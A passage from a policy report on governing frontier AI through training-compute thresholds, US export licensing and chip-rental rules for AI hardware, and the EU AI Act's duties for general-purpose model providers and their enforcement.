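MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the low figure. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI also expects one or two years to pass before an agreement takes effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP will by then produce what takes 3 to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, about the level of the two models just mentioned. People could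 keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Aguirre and Miotti place a wide licensing band between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A regulator can refuse any training run in this band that looks dangerous, so the threshold for a ban can be higher. This preserves more of the benefits of AI, but the regulator has to recognise the danger in time. MIRI's ban depends much less on such judgement. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far to trust a licensing authority and partly about how close dangerous AI is. MIRI's threshold will seem far too low to someone who thinks superintelligence needs at least 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, while a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> will seem useless to someone who thinks better algorithms could produce it with 10<sup>25</sup>.

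The limits on cluster size give inspectors time. A cluster at Miotti's upper limit, about 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed would need almost eight years to reach the banned 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit, ten times higher, would need about nine and a half months. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic at about half of full speed. Under the assumptions used above for the US rule, the same chips would take five years.

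Low thresholds are also harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find a cluster of 16 H100s, but it accepts this weakness because it thinks setting the threshold too high would be more dangerous.

### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways, which call for opposite corrections. First, the largest training runs keep growing, so an old threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Heim and Koessler put this growth at about fourfold a year since 2010. In 2024, they placed the frontier between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and no company had officially reported a model above 10<sup>26</sup>. By late 2025, Epoch AI estimated the largest runs at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which had marked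 the lower edge of the frontier. A regulator who wants to supervise only a few leading developers has to raise the threshold, and Belfield expects the widely used figure of 10<sup>26</sup> to be raised.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability by about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI research by Ho and colleagues (2024), which MIRI cites. The table applies that rate to the EU's threshold and shows how long the same work would take on 758 H100s, the most that the US rule allows without a licence.

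| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed to match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> today | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Time on 758 H100s | 386 days | 129 days | 43 days | 14 days |

After three years, the EU would have to lower its threshold 27-fold to cover models with the same ability, while the largest training runs would grow 64-fold if the old trend continued. Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Together with the 27-fold drop in the computing needed, this would cut the cost of matching today's model about 70-fold. On their optimistic estimate of $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the cost would fall to about $100,000, which many university departments could afford.

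The rate of improvement is the least certain part of this projection. It is an average for language models, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly. MIRI believes newer data show a much faster trend. After three years of sixfold annual improvement, 758 H100s would need less than two days. A treaty could try to slow the trend. MIRI proposes banning research into more efficient algorithms and limiting monitored training runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. Limits on compute might also help, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

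Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with at least 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for this, though they don't expect these techniques to make up for a much smaller training run.

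A model can also become more capable during use, by reasoning at length before it replies or by producing a hundred answers and picking the best one. Neither method changes its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, surveyed the regimes for models in September 2026 and found that all depended on training compute and none imposed a duty because of inference. The US rule on data centres partly covers inference, because 12 million TPP counts the same however the chips are used. However, the rule applies only to certain foreign customers.

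*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute into one measure, a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, ten times as much computing per answer would offset a training run ten times smaller. The measure reflects how people use current models, but it would be hard to turn into law because the customer often decides how long a model works on a problem. The same model could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another. A regulator could instead require developers to test each model with the most inference compute a well-funded user might buy.

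In distillation, a small model learns much of a stronger model's ability by training on its answers, but the small model's own training compute may stay far below the threshold. The EU's method would count the compute used to generate those answers, but apparently not the much larger amount used to train the stronger model.

Problems like these led the computer scientist Sara Hooker to conclude in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, a criticism that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) develops further. Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooked what the thresholds are for. In the EU, passing the threshold starts an examination, and a mistake means that a developer does some unnecessary paperwork or the regulator misses some information. This is a good defence of a reporting duty, but a much weaker one of a treaty that bans training above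 a fixed figure, because no later examination corrects the mistake. MIRI answers that tests come too late if the model is already dangerous, so a ban has to rely on something measurable in advance. That is true, but a ban therefore needs a much better-founded threshold than a reporting duty does, and nobody has one yet.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal analysis, argues that every compute threshold should come with a way to update it. The simplest way is a scheduled review. Heim and Koessler recommend one at least every couple of months, a pace that is realistic for a specialised agency but not for a parliament.

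A review achieves little if the reviewers cannot change the threshold, so the legislature also has to delegate that power. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the threshold without a new law, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler find the mention of hardware confusing. Cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP more dangerous, though they allow more developers to cross the threshold. The Act also omits two reasons that Heim and Koessler think matter more, namely better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope. If hospitals and power companies improve their defences against AI-assisted hacking, for example, the threshold may not need to fall as fast as algorithms improve.

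Delegating the power to set thresholds creates two problems. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead and cannot be sure which threshold will apply when they finish. They will also lobby whoever sets it. A minimum notice period would help them plan, but it would also give them time to rush to finish a run under the old threshold.

A threshold can also move by formula. Heim and Koessler describe one that stays at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model, which would have been about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in late 2025 and would rise with every new record. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it releases older models from supervision even if they are still dangerous. It also requires knowing how much compute the largest run used, which companies often keep secret. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the US export rule of January 2025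 used an adjustable threshold to decide which models it covered. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no experience of how well the threshold would have worked.

Capability triggers deal with the ageing of compute thresholds more directly, because a model that can help someone make a virus is equally dangerous whether its training took 10<sup>26</sup> or 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. They work best as a second stage, after compute has determined who must run the tests. The results then determine what the developer must do next. Evidence about capabilities can also exempt models that a compute threshold covers unnecessarily. A developer above the EU's threshold can present evidence that its model poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission accepts this, the extra duties no longer apply.

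The two-stage system still misses models that never reach the compute threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities, training data and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Designation is the best of these remedies for a small distilled model, but the Commission will act in time only if it also tests some models below the threshold before their weights are public.

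Two thresholds would be better than one, because a single figure cannot both rise with the largest models and fall as improved algorithms reduce the compute needed to create a particular danger. The rising threshold would trigger the broadest duties, such as reporting and general testing, while the falling one would trigger only a few cheap tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The falling threshold would reach many more developers, including some universities, so its tests would have to be nearly automatic. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, similarly set a general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a separate one of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubted that the lower threshold was practical, because specialised biological models depend more on data quality and many groups can afford to train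 them.

Test results would show when either figure needs to change. A threshold is too high if models below it do as well on dangerous tasks as the models it originally covered, and probably too low if nearly every model above it passes the tests without raising concern. A regulator should also check whether declared totals cluster just below the threshold. Many training runs at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and hardly any at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> would suggest that developers are planning their runs, or their accounting, to avoid the rule.

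## Licensing the export and rental of AI chips

Governments control AI chips mainly through export licences. A licence permits a seller to send a controlled item abroad, or an owner to transfer it once it is there. American licences matter most, because US companies design most AI chips and the United States claims authority over many chips made elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US rules and issues the licences.

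### One shipment through the US system

Suppose an American server maker sells servers containing 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia. The seller first classifies the goods under the US control list. The most powerful AI chips fall under category 3A090.a, which starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Complete servers have their own category, 4A090, so building the chips into a server does not exempt them from the controls.

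The seller then checks the destination. Shipments to China have needed a licence since 2022. Shipments to dozens of other countries that the United States considers a security risk, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have needed one since 2023. The United States extended the requirement to Malaysia on 19 November 2026.

The buyer's ownership can also make a licence necessary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. Exporters must also check the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive some or all American goods without a licence.

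Some uses of the chips also require a licence if the seller has "knowledge" of the use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. If a Malaysian buyer was founded a month ago, has no customers and pays through a bank in Hong Kong, the seller has to find out who will use the chips.

| Recipient of 1,000 H200s | US licence needed? | Reason |
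|---|---|---|
| Chinese company with a site in China | Yes | Destination and owner |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Owner |
| Malaysian company with a site in Malaysia | Yes | Destination |
| American company with a site in Malaysia, serving American customers | No, but the exporter must report the sale | Exclusion for US-headquartered users |
| German company renting all the chips to a Chinese developer | Yes | Use |
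| German company renting them to European customers | No | – |

The seller applies online to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. The regulations set a starting position for each type of case. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its case is exceptional, while case-by-case review has no default answer. An approved licence specifies the goods, the quantity and the recipients, and usually sets conditions, such as security measures at the site. Regular buyers have sometimes had a faster route. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let the agency approve trusted foreign data centres in advance, to make deliveries quicker and more reliable.

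The Malaysian company also takes on duties. Shipping the servers to Thailand later would be a re-export, and selling them to another company in Malaysia would be a transfer within the country. Either may need a new US licence, even though no American takes part.

### How US law covers chips made abroad

TSMC fabricates the H200 in Taiwan and could ship it to Malaysia without it entering the United States. The chip would still be subject to US export law under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and almost every chip designer uses American software, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies design.

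BIS used this power in October 2023 against two Chinese designers of AI chips. It put them and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, on the Entity List, and foundries anywhere in the world then needed a US licence to supply them with chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025 BIS went further and warned companies that merely using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US law, with penalties that include prison, according to the same firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

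The United States has no inspectors in Taiwanese factories. Foreign manufacturers comply mostly because they would otherwise lose access to American machines, software and customers. The rule therefore weakens as manufacturers learn to work without American equipment, and China's government is paying its own industry to do so.

A foundry may also not know what it is making, since a Chinese designer can order through a front company and describe an AI chip as something harmless. To address this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have good evidence that it is not. One accepted form of evidence is a trusted packaging company's confirmation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an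 H100 has 80 billion). The November 2026 rule removed some of these ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

### From 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the same calculating speed but slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the test so that it covered both chips, and introduced the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. In December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines to the controls and extended US jurisdiction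 to more foreign-made goods.

The most ambitious licensing rule came in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies were exempt, and most other countries had quotas. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. A cloud provider might therefore have aided a violation if a foreign customer trained a controlled model on rented American chips and then took the weights abroad without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether a customer intended to export its model.

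The rule usefully treated diversion as a worldwide problem. Smugglers who cannot buy chips in one country will try another, and quotas everywhere would have limited the total they could buy. But the rule also ranked countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland below Washington's closest allies. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, companies would have had to comply from 15 May.

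BIS took another 18 months to repeal the rule formally. A draft repeal went to the White House for review in February 2026, and BIS withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime the rule remained law, but nobody enforced it, and companies had to judge the risks of non-compliance for themselves, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling on whether the May 2025 press release was itself a regulation.

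After BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether this also applied to the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which the rule had moved into a new section of the regulations. BIS did not confirm that it was still enforcing the requirement until 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Even then, it let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice. The delay was serious because an exporter could have supplied a Chinese subsidiary in Southeast Asia during that year and claimed, with some plausibility, to have misunderstood the law.

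The formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the control on model weights, so US export rules no longer have a specific category for the weights of frontier models. However, the government had shown in June, with its order against Anthropic, that it was willing to apply export law to a finished model without such a category.

### China's access to the H200

While BIS was still working out a replacement, the administration loosened the controls on sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the rule's limit of 21,000, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far above it.

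An applicant must meet many conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that foundries will not divert capacity from American customers. A US laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample of each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

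The cap on shipments is generous. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Measured by processing speed, those chips would equal more than half of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Several of the other conditions protect American buyers from shortages and have little to do with how Chinese users might use the chips. The conditions on use are the hardest to verify, because BIS can examine Nvidia's sales records in California but needs the Chinese government's consent to visit a data centre in China.

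Chinese companies have bought few of these chips under licence. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and spoke of a "paucity of orders" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, in which he said it was probably many years behind. Beijing's policy is at least part of the reason. In January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to keep the H200 out, and later that month that the government had approved a first batch. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad than they could buy at home, which made the H200 less attractive.

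### The rule of November 2026

Until November, renting AI chips was legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import B200s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

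The new rule appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later, without prior public comment. The timing was partly due to a scandal. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that an associate of Huang's at the Chinese company Megaspeed had helped to arrange $12 billion in chip deals, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS published the rule, but its press release (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

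The rule controls chips according to their use and doesn't declare rental to be an export, which leaves most of the old legal position intact. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, to serve companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS decides these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial a Chinese company faces if it tries to buy the same chips for its own site in Malaysia.

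The licence requirement also covers changes of use after purchase. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers, even second-hand, needs a licence when it starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the limit. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. US export law normally ignores a small share of American content in foreign goods, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

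Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with four sites of 700 H100s each would exceed the limit if the sites formed one network and Chinese customers rented them all. Without the links, each site would be below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so may be a sensible precaution or a way to avoid the limit, depending on the company's reasons.

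Shipments of any size to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion there. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. The exemption may reasonably reflect who is likely to smuggle, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets. It does not let them rent chips above the limit to Chinese companies, because the control on data centres applies everywhere.

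Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not "face future export restrictions". Because operators must have the licence by then, their business depends on how quickly BIS processes applications. Morrison Foerster also finds that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which could discourage operators from coming forward.

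In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Some loopholes remain. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for serving users, whose questions can go to any site. Even a single site below the limit is useful for training. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. The same work would take about five months on 758 H100s.

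The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media. A customer can use the same chips to rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. The control covers chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States appears to fall outside it.

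### Customer checks by cloud providers

The November rule requires data-centre operators to establish who owns each customer, directly and indirectly, and to add up what related customers use. Banks make similar checks when they open accounts, but they have had decades to develop their methods and can consult registers and credit agencies. Many of the smaller companies that rent out AI chips have only a few dozen staff.

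Ownership is the easiest thing to disguise. A Chinese developer can rent through a Singaporean company with a local director, or through a reseller that buys capacity in bulk. It can also move its headquarters to Singapore, and may then no longer count as a Chinese company under the rule, even if its engineers have not moved. A rule based on who controls the company, including who appoints its managers and who receives the trained weights, would catch more of these arrangements but require much more investigation.

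An operator can gather some evidence itself from how customers use its chips. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas demand from answering users rises and falls with the time of day. An operator should question a new customer that has no public product but rents 2,000 chips around the clock, as well as apparently unrelated customers whose machines exchange data. Operators can see these patterns without reading customers' files, which answers part of the privacy objection, but they cannot tell from the patterns whether a model is dangerous.

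In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. Such a rule would close the gap in the November rule and cost large providers little, since they already collect most of the information for billing.

One argument for allowing more rental is that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip, whereas nobody can recall a chip sold to China. A Chinese developer who rents also has less reason to buy from Huawei. This argument depends on the provider checking its customers and on a government being willing to order a cut-off. Without customer checks, renting gives the developer nearly everything that owning would. A licence that allowed rental above the limit in return for monitoring would test the idea, and BIS could grant one under case-by-case review.

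### What depends on other governments

American controls on chipmaking equipment would achieve little if Dutch and Japanese companies sold the same machines to China. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine there. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, and it added two more models a year later. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Japanese controls came nine months after the American ones and the Dutch licence rules came eleven months after, and Chinese factories used the delay to buy what they could. China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023.

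Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to supply them. This gives Taiwanese prosecutors grounds to act against a company that supplies them without permission, which they would not have if the company had broken only American law.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship American AI chips. Singapore requires permits for goods on its own control list, which follows international agreements. A minister told its parliament in February 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce other states' unilateral export controls. Both governments want data centres, and both want good relations with Beijing and Washington. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements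 and a lower status in the US export system. These threats may lead to more permits and inspections, but officials who enforce a rule under pressure have little reason to report what they find.

China can retaliate, and it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. On 3 December 2024, a day after the American controls on memory chips, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths. In October it copied the American method by claiming authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value.

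A month later, the United States backed down on a rule it had just introduced, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organisations and so made it harder to evade controls through a subsidiary. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that rule on hold until November 2026, as part of a truce in which China suspended its October controls for the same period. China had shown that it could get an American export control lifted through bargaining, so the durability of a regime built on such controls depends on the rest of the trade relationship.

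### Unilateral, allied and treaty-based licensing

A government can impose or reverse a unilateral control quickly. BIS published the November rule on a Monday, and it was in force by Thursday. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, but by July it had agreed to let the sales go ahead. Buyers and foreign governments cannot plan around a policy that changes within three months, and those who lose most from it have an incentive to look for other suppliers.

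Allied controls keep buyers from turning to suppliers in other allied countries. They are most valuable for lithography machines and memory, where two or three countries have all the producers, and least necessary for finished AI chips, most of which the foreign direct product rule already covers. Allies can also agree on definitions, so that Dutch and American officials classify the same machine the same way. However, allied controls take longer to set up, and governments whose companies lose sales get a say in the decision.

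The Wassenaar Arrangement is a broader existing forum in which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its lists are not legally binding, and China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore are not members. It is useful for agreeing on technical descriptions, but it decides by consensus and is unlikely to adopt strict controls on AI chips while Russia, a member, can block them.

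Under a treaty, the exporting states would license chips by common criteria, and buyers that accepted inspections would have a claim to the chips. The nuclear order works partly this way, since countries that renounce weapons and admit inspectors get access to civilian nuclear technology. Access to chips would give countries such as Malaysia and Brazil a reason to cooperate that American threats do not. The main attraction of a treaty is that it could include China, which no allied scheme can do because China is the target. Including China is also the main obstacle, because the United States would have to sell it chips that it now withholds. For now, the most realistic choice is to combine allied controls on chipmaking machines and memory with customer checks that any country can adopt. The checks would still be useful under a treaty.

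### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Both sides in this dispute cite DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Months later, DeepSeek released V3, which performed close to leading American models after a training run on only 2,048 H800s. Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed, but Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence of a gap in the first rule than of what happens when the chips are unavailable. DeepSeek later switched from Huawei's chips back to Nvidia's, which fits the view that hardware still holds it back.

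Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that the controls had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, and the controls were more or less meant to reduce its share. His point about competitors is stronger, though Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that Chinese chipmakers will need years to make enough good chips.

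The gap in quality between the best American and Chinese models doesn't show how well export controls work, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, which critics consider too short a delay to justify the controls. But many other things affect the gap. Chinese developers learn from published research and from the answers of American models, and they have used smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips.

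Evidence about hardware is more direct. The large number of smuggled chips suggests that the controls keep Chinese companies short of chips they want, since people do not pay smugglers for something they can easily replace. The few orders for the H200 suggest the opposite, although Beijing's interference makes them hard to interpret. On balance, the controls have probably substantially reduced how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve, but have lowered the quality of their best models much less.

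The end of unlicensed rental on 17 February 2027 offers a better test than any so far because it has a fixed date. If the November rule works, Chinese customers should then leave Malaysia, and the price of renting AI chips there should fall relative to other countries. Chinese developers should also delay some models or do more of their training on Huawei chips. If neither the price nor the developers' behaviour changes in this way, and BIS has issued few licences, Chinese customers are probably still renting under other names.

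## Writing national rules for developing and releasing models

Export licences limit who can obtain the chips for a frontier model, but safety duties for developers that already have the chips must come from laws about the models themselves. A legislator can require developers to disclose what they do, manage risks in a set way, submit to an outside audit, let the government test a model before release, or wait for a licence. Most existing laws combine two or three of these.

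### The choices

Suppose a developer's new model is far better than earlier ones at finding security flaws in software, which would help both defenders and attackers.

Under a disclosure law, a developer must publish its test results and precautions, but may release the model whatever the results show. Such a law costs little and needs few expert officials, because researchers, customers and journalists do much of the checking. But a company can publish vague documents, and it has a fair reason to black out details that would help attackers. The law is probably failing if different companies' documents grow more alike and contain fewer results over time.

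Required risk management goes further by making the developer decide in advance how much hacking ability would be unacceptable without extra safeguards, test for it and act on the result. A company that sets its own limit can set it high or raise it once a model gets close, and the clearest warning sign is a developer loosening its limits shortly before a release. A regulator can set the limit instead, but its officials then need to understand the technology and keep up with it.

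An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, which is easier than judging whether the model is safe, but a company that follows a weak plan can pass. Developers usually pay their auditors, and few firms have the skills to do audits, so auditors may be reluctant to upset a client. Accidents at companies with clean audits would suggest that auditors are checking the wrong things.

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor has, and early access gives officials time to repair their own systems. But testing alone doesn't stop a release, and it takes time. If each test took 30 days, a developer that releases a new model every four months would spend a quarter of that period waiting.

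Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator approves it, so unresolved doubts about the model delay its release. This is most valuable when nobody can undo a mistake, as with published weights. The drawbacks are delay, wrongful refusals and a great deal of power for the regulator. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any such approval requirement would become a political tool for later administrations. It prefers that companies voluntarily share new models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department. A licensing system has failed if applications pile up or if the regulator approves them all without requiring changes.

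### The European Union

The EU AI Act relies on disclosure and required risk management. The European Commission can test models and have them taken off the market, but a developer does not need its approval to release one.

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. These providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold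 or of learning that it will. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models pose a systemic risk.

These duties are very general, and the details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. A company that does not sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

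A company that signs that chapter writes a framework defining how much risk it will accept in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. By the time it releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The office does not have to approve the report before the release but can challenge it later. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the company cannot find qualified ones.

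This design's weakness is that the regulator mostly sees what the company chooses to measure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify compute use and evaluation results itself.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

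Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the powers that the AI Office now has:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model to evaluate it
- require a provider to correct faults or reduce risks
- in serious cases, have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model
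- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The two limits on fines are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For one with €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The AI Office prefers to begin by discussing problems informally with the company, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, it can send a formal request for information. A company that ignores the first request receives a second, and can be fined for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

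The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that they covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned its strongest power: "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

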